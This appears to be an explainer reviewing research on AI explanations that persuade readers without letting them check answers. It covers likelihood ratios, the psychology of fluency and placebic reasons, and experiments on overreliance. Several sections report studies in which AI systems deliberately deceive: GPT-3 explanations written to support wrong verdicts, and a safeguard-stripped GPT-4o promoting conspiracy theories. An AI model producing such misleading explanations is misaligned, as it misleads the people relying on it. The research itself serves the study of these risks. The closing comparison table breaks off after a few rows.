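# AI explanations that persuade without letting people check the conclusion

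## Checking a conclusion and being convinced by it

AI systems usually give reasons with their answers. A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis lists the symptoms that fit it, and one that solves an equation writes out the steps. These reasons can let a person check whether the answer is right. They can also make the person more confident in the answer without helping them check it, and the person may not notice the difference. This matters most when the answer is wrong, because a reader who can check it will probably catch the error, while one who has only been reassured probably will not.

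Suppose, for example, that someone asks an AI system whether 8,633 is prime, meaning that no whole number divides it except 1 and itself. The system correctly answers that it is not prime, and adds that numbers of this kind usually have factors. That is true, since roughly seven in ten of the nearby numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 have factors (numbers with other endings are divisible by 2 or 5). But the same explanation applies equally well to 8,629, which is prime.

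Suppose the system instead adds "89 × 97 = 8,633". The reader can subtract 3 times 89 (267) from 100 times 89 (8,900), get 8,633, and confirm that the number is not prime. This doesn't require trusting the system or knowing how it found the factors. Without them, the obvious method is to divide 8,633 by every prime up to its square root, which is just under 93. That would take 24 divisions, because 89 is the last of the 24 primes in that range.

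This check can confirm the conclusion but cannot refute it. If the system had offered 83 × 104, the reader would have got 8,632 and rejected the explanation, but 8,633 would still not be prime. Failed attempts to factorise 8,629 prove it prime only if they cover every candidate factor. Similarly, a route that runs into a wall does not show that a maze has no exit.

### The terms

Verification, or checking, means finding out whether a conclusion is correct by a procedure that would probably have exposed it if it were wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines it more briefly, as determining whether a candidate answer is correct. People often think they have checked an AI's conclusion when they have reread its argument and found it sensible. Under the first definition, this isn't checking if an argument for the wrong answer would have seemed just as sensible.

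A reader's checking budget is the time, skill and money they can spend on checking one conclusion. An explanation is checkable for a given reader if it lets them verify the conclusion within that budget. It often contains a certificate, which is evidence that makes an answer quick to check even if the answer was hard to find. For example, the pair 89 and 97 is a certificate for the factors of 8,633, because a reader can multiply them to check the answer. Fok and Weld borrow the term from computer science, along with the example of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each link once.

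A persuasive explanation raises a reader's confidence in a conclusion, whether or not it helps the reader check it. This is fine when the reader can also check the conclusion, as with "89 × 97 = 8,633", but it becomes a problem when only confidence rises. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did a hard task unaided, then saw an AI's prediction, and then saw an explanation for the prediction. They got 37% of the task right unaided. Their average confidence was 3.66 unaided, 3.61 after the prediction and 3.81 after the explanation, but their accuracy was no higher after the explanation than after the prediction alone.

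A faithful explanation accurately describes how the system reached its answer. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, called an explanation descriptive if it matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that match to suit the reader. The distinction is useful but doesn't cover checking, because an explanation can match the model closely and still give the reader no way to test the answer. Most of what chatbots write isn't presented as a faithful explanation anyway. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use "explanation" for the details that support an answer, which tell the reader why the answer is correct and not necessarily why the model produced it. For example, a written-out multiplication of 89 × 97 lets the reader check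 the product even if the system recalled it from its training data or stumbled on it.

Whether an explanation can be checked depends on the reader as well as the text. For example, one quick proof that 8,629 is prime lists the prime factors of 8,628, which are 2, 3 and 719, and gives another number whose powers leave certain remainders when divided by 8,629. A mathematician with a computer can check this proof in a moment, but someone who can multiply and doesn't know the theorem behind it has to take the mathematician's word that it shows 8,629 is prime.

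Whether people can check a conclusion from its explanation also depends on the task. Fok and Weld compare two cases in which an AI explains its answer by highlighting text. When the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a reader can confirm the answer from the highlighted words "born in Ulm" if they trust the source. When the question is whether a film review is favourable, a few highlighted compliments are not enough, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, the facts available at the time do not determine the answer, so no explanation could make it fully checkable.

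Psychologists who study groups described the same dependence on the audience much earlier. Fok and Weld trace the idea to Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos, who in 1980 asked when one member of a group can demonstrate a solution to the rest. The group needs a shared system of words or mathematics and enough information to reach a solution within it. The members who could not solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to show them.

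### How far an explanation should move belief

Probability theory gives a rule for what an explanation is worth as evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(explanation | conclusion true) / P(explanation | conclusion false)

The prior odds are the reader's odds on the conclusion before seeing the explanation, and the posterior odds are their odds after seeing it. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its numerator is the probability that the reader would have seen such an explanation if the conclusion were true, and its denominator is the probability that they would have seen one if the conclusion were false.

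A reader who is 70% sure that a number is not prime has odds of 7 to 3. If the system could have argued just as well for a false conclusion, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the reader should remain 70% sure however good the argument sounds. For example, the system could say "Numbers of this kind usually have factors" about 8,633, which is not prime, or about 8,629, which is. A newcomer may learn from this argument why 70% is a sensible starting point, but can't use it to work out which of the two numbers is prime.

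Suppose instead that the explanation allows a check that 95% of true conclusions and 5% of false ones pass. A pass multiplies the odds by 95/5, or 19, raising them from 7:3 to 133:3, or a belief of about 98%. A failure multiplies the original odds by 5/95, lowering belief to about 11%.

A one-sided check can prove a conclusion but not disprove it, so success and failure change a reader's confidence by different amounts. Suppose a system finds a true factorisation for 60% of composite numbers and none for primes. If a reader is initially 70% confident that a number is composite, a factorisation that multiplies out correctly makes them certain, barring slips in the arithmetic. If the system fails to find one, their confidence falls only to about 48%, because the system also fails on 40% of composite numbers.

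The cognitive psychologist Ulrike Hahn bases a general account of what makes an argument good on this ratio. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, gives the example of a drug that someone calls safe because clinical trials have found no side effects. If nobody has run any trials, the statement gives no reason to think the drug is safe, because "no side effects found" is then as likely for a dangerous drug as for a safe one. If ten trials have been run, the same statement is strong evidence. The two arguments differ in strength even though they have the same form, a point that Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, had already made about many of the textbook fallacies. Hahn also warns against measuring an argument's quality by how many people it convinces, since the fact that an argument convinces people does not show that it should.

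Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* bears on how close the ratio is to 1 when an argument's author had settled on the conclusion in advance. The essay argues that the process that picked a conclusion determines how good it is, and that arguments written afterwards to support it change nothing. Yudkowsky also cautions against using this to dismiss every conclusion one dislikes, since even a hired advocate may point out that the sun is shining.

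A convincing argument is usually some evidence for its conclusion, because many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly. If an advocate can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a convincing case should raise belief from 70% to about 78%. The evidence is weaker when the advocate is better at arguing for false claims. If the advocate could make a convincing case for 85% of them, the same case would raise belief to only 71%.

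Some evidence suggests that current AI systems can be advocates of this kind. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, which had been told to argue either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in this and two companion experiments false. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment measured how far people's beliefs moved, which is not quite the likelihood ratio. Still, people who move about as far towards a false claim as away from it cannot use the feeling of being convinced to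 test whether the claim is true.

The same work shows that the symmetry does not always hold. Arguments against the theories moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points while the fall stayed near 11. A later model, GPT-5.2, followed the instruction to promote a theory in only about a fifth of conversations. The ratio therefore depends on the system and its instructions, and a reader usually sees neither. The reader doesn't need to know anything about the system to check 89 × 97. No two smaller whole numbers multiply to a prime, so the denominator is zero regardless of who offers the pair.

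### Three measures

Experimenters cannot directly observe a reader's likelihood ratios, but they can count which AI answers readers accept. Correct-answer acceptance is the share of correct answers that readers accept, and wrong-answer acceptance is the share of incorrect answers that they accept. Researchers call accepting an incorrect answer overreliance. Discrimination is correct-answer acceptance minus wrong-answer acceptance. When it is zero, readers cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. An ideal explanation would lead readers to accept every correct answer, which computer scientists call completeness, and reject every wrong one, which they call soundness. The figures below are invented.

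| What readers see | Correct-answer acceptance | Wrong-answer acceptance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Answer with a merely persuasive explanation | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Answer with a checkable explanation | 80% | 10% | 70 points |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers by 20 points, but it doesn't help readers tell them apart. An experimenter who looked only at the first column would call it a success. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on how often the AI is right. If half the answers are correct, readers judge 60% of them rightly with or without the persuasive explanation. If 80% are correct, the same explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, because readers accept more answers and most of the answers are correct.

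A pattern close to the invented one has appeared in AI systems that grade other systems' answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models questions about images together with proposed answers, with and without a plausible explanation. Human readers may behave differently. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to competitive-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Most of the participants could not solve the problems, and half the answers were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw the answer alone, some saw a one-sided argument for it, and some saw the model's reasoning trace (the working it generates before answering). Other groups saw other formats. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

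| Readers | Explanation | Correct-answer acceptance | Wrong-answer acceptance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges (Cai and colleagues) | None | 76.7% | 57.6% | 19.1 points |
| AI judges | Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 17.1 points |
| People (Palod and colleagues) | None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| People | One-sided case | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| People | Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

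For the AI judges, both acceptance rates rose by more than ten points, and discrimination hardly changed. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so accuracy alone would have hidden the rise in acceptance. Cai and colleagues use a measure from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. They convert each acceptance rate into a position on the normal curve before subtracting one from the other, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room left to move. That measure showed no clear average change either.

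The human results do not fit Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". People who saw either one accepted many more correct answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about as many wrong ones, so their discrimination was higher. But each condition had only 25 people judging eight answers, or about 100 judgements each of correct and wrong answers, so the difference in discrimination between two conditions has a standard error of about 10 points. The observed differences of 10 and 15 points could be chance, and the data are too few to tell whether the explanations informed these readers somewhat or not at all.

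## Why a fluent explanation raises confidence

In the experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people became more confident but no more accurate after reading an AI's explanation. Psychologists have proposed several possible mechanisms for this. Many of the supporting experiments used human speakers, household devices or trivia and predate chatbots by decades, so applying their findings to AI takes some extrapolation. A few also provide weaker evidence than their reputation suggests.

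### Reasons that contain no information

People may respond to the form of a reason without attending to its content. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested this at a photocopier in a New York university. An experimenter asked 120 people who were about to make copies to let them use the machine first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, told some "because I'm in a rush", and told others "because I have to make copies". The last reason is empty, or "placebic", because anyone who asks to use a photocopier has copies to make. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

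| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Empty | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Real | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for big favours it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues took this as a sign that people pay attention to the content of a reason once agreeing is inconvenient.

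Popular accounts often leave out the results for big favours. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman objects to this omission and to the size of the experiment. He calculates that for small favours, the 33-point gap between giving no reason and giving an empty one has a standard error of 14 points. When small and big favours are combined, the gap is 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

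Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, partially replicated Langer's copying-machine experiment and did not get the same result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". If they had noticed only the word "because", they would have treated the two alike. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, also did not reproduce the original finding, although Folkes had changed some of the wording. Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman accepts that this may be true but points out that it is a much weaker claim than the one most readers took from the experiment.

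Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with software. Thirty people used a mock diet app to plan meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without them did.

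The salad result is uncertain for two reasons. First, if four people out of twenty were going to choose salad anyway, chance would put all four in the same group of ten about 9% of the time. Second, the empty explanation told people that they would "reach the best result" by following the recommendation. This was relevant, whether or not it was true, because the imagined mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would make her results much worse. The four people who followed the empty explanation said they wanted the best possible result for her.

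In a larger experiment, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (*Beyond Satisfaction*, 2025) asked 189 people to choose when imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer after each attempt. One group saw only the answer, one also got explanations with real information about how to choose, and one also got empty explanations. Participants found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying. In ten further cases without help, those who had read the real explanations made smaller errors than those who had read the empty ones. The empty explanations had no detectable benefit over no explanation, so people's satisfaction did not show whether they had learned anything.

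Other experiments show limits to the effect. Shymanski and colleagues cite work by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when readers thought they came from a person, but not from a machine. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. An empty explanation may raise trust when nobody examines it, but a visibly poor one can reduce trust. Chatbots write more like people than the diet app did, so Liu's result for explanations attributed to people may be the better guide to them, but this is a guess.

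### Supposing that a claim is true

Explaining why something might be true can also make people more confident that it is. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments on this effect. In one set, by Lee Ross and colleagues, people read a clinical patient's case history and explained a particular event in the patient's later life. They then rated that event as more likely than did people who had not explained it, even when they knew from the start that the event was hypothetical.

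Koehler argued that people have to treat a claim as true for a while to explain it. During that time they interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour and look less hard for alternatives, and some of this bias remains when they go back to judging whether the claim is true. Explaining why the opposite might be true weakens the effect.

In most of these experiments, people wrote the explanations themselves. To follow an AI's explanation, readers also have to suppose that the conclusion is true, though they do less of the explaining, so the effect may be smaller. But an AI can supply a plausible explanation for a claim that the reader could not have explained alone.

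### Feeling that one understands

People are also poor judges of how well they understand something. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The same people then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because they had noticed gaps while trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much stronger for explanations of how things work than for facts, procedures or film plots, so it isn't just general overconfidence.

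Shymanski and colleagues summarise an experiment by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people received explanations of some of an AI system's individual decisions. They overestimated how well they understood the system, especially if they weren't experts in the subject. Their ratings fell after they took a test of their understanding, which someone who just reads an AI's explanation doesn't do.

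In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, the philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) points out that in science too, a good explanation often produces a satisfying feeling of understanding, and that people treat this feeling as a sign that the explanation is correct. But overconfidence and hindsight bias (the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once one knows it) can produce the same feeling for a false explanation.

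Even if Trout's argument is right, the feeling may still have some value. A mathematician who feels that a proof makes sense is probably right more often than not, because years of finding mistakes have trained that feeling. Someone new to the subject lacks that training.

### Length, fluency and tone

The way an explanation is written can affect confidence even if its content stays the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people AI answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Similarly, earlier research cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that readers of long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

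Length may be a reasonable clue to how much a human writer knows, because someone who knows little about a subject usually runs out of things to write. But a language model can write five paragraphs for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so length is little help in judging its answers. Readers may still trust longer explanations out of habit.

The effect of length also depends on how much the reader cares. Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave students strong or weak arguments for a university proposal. Students who would not be affected by the proposal agreed with it more when they read more arguments, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Among students who would be affected, adding strong arguments increased agreement and adding weak ones reduced it.

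Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily people take something in, which depends on more than how well it is written. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true somewhat more often, even though the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. The effect was small, and a reader who knew where Osorno is would not have needed this cue.

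Tone can have a similar effect. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with a fake AI health assistant that gave some false information. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help*, 477 people took part, and one false claim was that ginger could treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some people used a version that made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while others used one that gave instant, impersonal replies. People trusted the chattier version more, even when its information was wrong. Liao and Sundar think that conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines are too rigid to make good judgements. Because the two versions differed in several ways, it is hard to tell how much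 each difference mattered.

### What readers look at

Reading an explanation also takes time, some of which people may otherwise have spent looking at the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan. Sixteen nurses and ward managers wore eye-tracking glasses while they accepted or declined six suggestions, once with short explanations such as "reduction of overstaffing" and once without.

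With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced independent checking and mainly reassured people.

That may be right, but people may have spent longer on the suggestions simply because the explanations added text there to read. On average they spent about 14 seconds more on the suggestions and 20 seconds less on the plan, but these changes in total time were not statistically reliable. They also spent about five seconds more on a list of broken scheduling rules, which is a form of checking, but this difference could also be due to chance.

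The explanations also did not clearly change what people decided. On average, participants accepted 4.44 of the six suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them, and they rated their confidence at 5.69 out of 7 without explanations and 5.75 with them. The experiment had only 16 participants, three of whom never noticed the explanations, so it could have missed a modest effect. It showed where people looked, but it did not measure whether they accepted bad suggestions more often, so it does not show whether they missed any errors as a result.

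### When people can spot a weak argument

Some cognitive scientists think people are harder to fool than this suggests. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that listeners judge whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether a claim fits what they already know. They call this epistemic vigilance. They argue that people could not have come to rely so heavily on communication without it, because listeners who simply believed what they heard would have been too easy to exploit. Hugo Mercier, one of the group, has since argued that people are better at evaluating other people's arguments than at producing their own.

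In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche et al., 2016), people solved simple logic problems and wrote down their reasons. The experimenters later showed them some of their own arguments as if they came from someone else. Among those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when their original answer had been wrong. People judged the same argument more critically when they thought it was someone else's.

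People can also be critical of AI explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that people believed deceptive explanations less when the reasons didn't logically support the AI's verdict. Costello and colleagues' results also fit this view, since very large changes in belief came more often from arguments against conspiracy theories than from arguments for them.

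The logic problems contained everything people needed to judge the arguments, but an AI's explanation often doesn't. Suppose a chatbot claims that 8,633 is prime because 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 do not divide it. Every step is true, and a careful reader could confirm each one, but the chatbot stopped too early, since 89 divides 8,633. Readers will see the gap at once if they know that the search has to cover every prime up to the square root. Without that knowledge, they could read the argument ten times and find nothing wrong.

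In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The bad ones mostly restated the finding, and people without training could tell the two apart. But when the experimenters added a logically irrelevant sentence about the brain, untrained people and students on a neuroscience course found the bad explanations much more satisfying, while neuroscience experts did not. The untrained readers didn't recognise that the brain facts were irrelevant. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites studies of advice from both people and software in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they lacked prior knowledge.

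People often ask AI about things they don't know. Caring more about the answer may make them read more carefully, as it did for Petty and Cacioppo's students, but it doesn't give them the knowledge they lack.

An argument that looks sound should raise a reader's confidence more if the reader is good at spotting flawed ones. Suppose true conclusions come with sound arguments, which always look sound, and false conclusions come with flawed ones. If a reader can spot 80% of the flawed arguments, an argument that looks sound has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5, and should raise confidence in its conclusion from 70% to about 92%. If the reader can spot only 10%, the ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and confidence should rise from 70% to only about 72%. A reader who has found no flaw may not know which case they are in.

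## What people do when a wrong answer comes with an explanation

Readers may not know how well they spot flawed arguments, but experimenters can measure this by showing them right and wrong AI answers, with and without explanations.

### Explanations before chatbots

By 2021, several experiments seemed to show that AI explanations help people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people follow it more often, even an empty explanation, will improve their decisions.

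Bansal and colleagues looked for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Two tasks were to judge whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, and the third was to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted important words or phrases in the reviews. For the LSAT questions, they were short arguments written by a researcher using a revision book.

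On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw highlights explaining the answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not reliably improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. But on the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw highlights picked by a researcher found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and confidence.

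These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see that the AI had misread those reviews, and relied on it less after a few obvious mistakes. The AI misjudged only 8 of the 50 reviews in each set and 7 of the 20 LSAT questions, so one or two unusual items could have changed the result.

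### The pull of a wrong answer

People may accept a wrong answer even without an explanation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any of the six questions.

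In one of the five experiments, with 812 people, those who had no access to the AI declined to answer 17% of the questions, and their accuracy was 28%. Those who could ask the AI declined only 1%, and their accuracy was 10%, but their average confidence was more than twice as high.

Other people in the same experiment won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They asked the AI slightly less often. Their accuracy was 17%, compared with 33% for people who played for money without the AI. They still declined only 2% of the questions and lost about six cents per question on average, although declining would have cost them nothing. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people again declined far fewer questions than people without AI.

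Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But whether the reliance was sensible depends on what the participants knew. Someone who usually gets right answers from chatbots has some reason to expect another, at least until the mistakes become obvious.

These experiments varied whether people had AI advice but not whether the advice came with an explanation, so they cannot show what an explanation adds. They do suggest that it may sometimes add little, because if people already accept nearly every wrong answer, an explanation can hardly make them accept more.

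### Adding an explanation

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of the explanation itself by showing 308 people answers from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta answered half of them incorrectly. Some of its answers came alone, while others came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to sources, or both.

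Without links, explanations raised people's agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

On its own, the 4.6-point rise for wrong answers could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3 points. Averaging over answers with and without links gives stronger evidence. Explanations then raised agreement with wrong answers from 73.2% to 79.9%, a rise of about 2.8 standard errors. They raised agreement with right answers by a similar amount, from 70.3% to 79.1%. Kim and colleagues note that an earlier, smaller fact-checking experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues also found that explanations increased reliance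 on wrong answers.

People's opinions of the explanations did not help them find the mistakes. They rated how well Theta had justified its answer on a scale of 1 to 7. Without links, adding an explanation raised this rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed the mistake. People wanted to ask one 65% of the time when Theta gave a wrong answer alone, but 28% of the time when it added an explanation.

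*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations do more damage. In the study, 320 people read short profiles and predicted whether a student had passed a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters of them also saw explanations, which were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

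Marusich and colleagues found that only neutral explanations reliably made people follow the AI more often than its prediction alone did. They had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and become less accurate. Instead, the explanations' effect seemed to fade when they were extremely persuasive, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. Accuracy was about the same in all the groups. About 30% of people were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive one, but this difference could be due to chance.

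In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. This would explain why following the AI more often did not make people more accurate. Alternatively, the effect on accuracy may have been too small to detect. If people had followed the AI 5 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would have risen by only about 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

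No explanation could have made these predictions fully checkable, and the same is true of predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. One profile described a 17-year-old who studied five to ten hours a week and had never failed a class, which makes a pass more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

### Explanations written to deceive

In the experiments so far, the explanations supported whatever answer the AI gave. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* describes an experiment in which about half of the AI's verdicts were deliberately wrong. The 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements as true or false, saw the AI's verdict on each, and could then change their rating. Some people saw only the verdicts, while others also saw short explanations that GPT-3 had written to support them.

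Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with explanations. These deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than the honest ones. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not necessarily harder to mislead.

A published example suggests one reason why the deceptive explanations were so persuasive. A false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation reported only that the organisation had said nothing about such an event, while the deceptive one described a national bus tour and named a city on its route. It's hard to give vivid details about something that did not happen, so an honest explanation of why a claim is false may often seem less detailed than an invented story.

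The researchers generated several explanations for each statement and used a program to select the best. The results therefore show what someone trying to deceive could achieve, and may overstate the effect of an ordinary chatbot's mistakes.

Another published example is mislabeled. It treats the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and labels as deceptive an explanation that black boxes are bright orange. Black boxes are bright orange, so anyone who believed the "deceptive" explanation was right. One such error would not overturn the result, but it may show that checking a plausible explanation is harder than it looks. The researchers report that each of them had independently checked the explanations after instruction from a professional fact-checker.

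### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues found that links to sources affected people differently from explanations. When Theta's answer came with links but no explanation, agreement with right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%, and agreement with wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. Links let readers check an answer without relying on the chatbot's own argument.

People opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time. The figure was 24% for those who had links but did not open them and 20% when there were no links. These differences don't show how much opening a source helps, because more careful people may have been more likely to open one.

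Adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which removed most of the links' benefit. People also opened sources slightly less often with an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance. All the sources were real, and they tended to be accurate and relevant. Broken or irrelevant links would not help readers check an answer, but could still make it look more trustworthy.

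People sometimes noticed problems in the explanations. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. For example, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent.

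People needed only careful reading and simple arithmetic to spot these contradictions, but most still accepted the answers. The comparison is rough because the contradictory and consistent explanations came from different questions. People may have found some of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations less plausible to begin with.

### Problems that readers cannot solve

Theta's questions were about facts that anyone could look up. Palod and colleagues instead used problems from JEE Advanced, a difficult entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. They wanted readers who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem, since people who can solve it have little need for an explanation. Participants earned a 25-cent bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

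The answers and reasoning traces came from the model DeepSeek R1. Besides the answer alone, the one-sided case and the full reasoning trace, the experiment tested two formats that are also common or easy to produce. One was a short summary of the trace, similar to what some AI companies show users instead of the full trace. The other was a pair of arguments, one for the answer and one against it.

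The table compares these formats with those that Kim and colleagues tested. For each format, it shows the percentage-point change in acceptance relative to showing people the answer alone.

| Experiment | Added to the answer | Correct-answer acceptance | Wrong-answer acceptance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | +11.0 | +4.6 | +6.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | +6.2 | −10.0 | +16.2 |
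| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and links | +12.7 | −1.3 | +14.0 |
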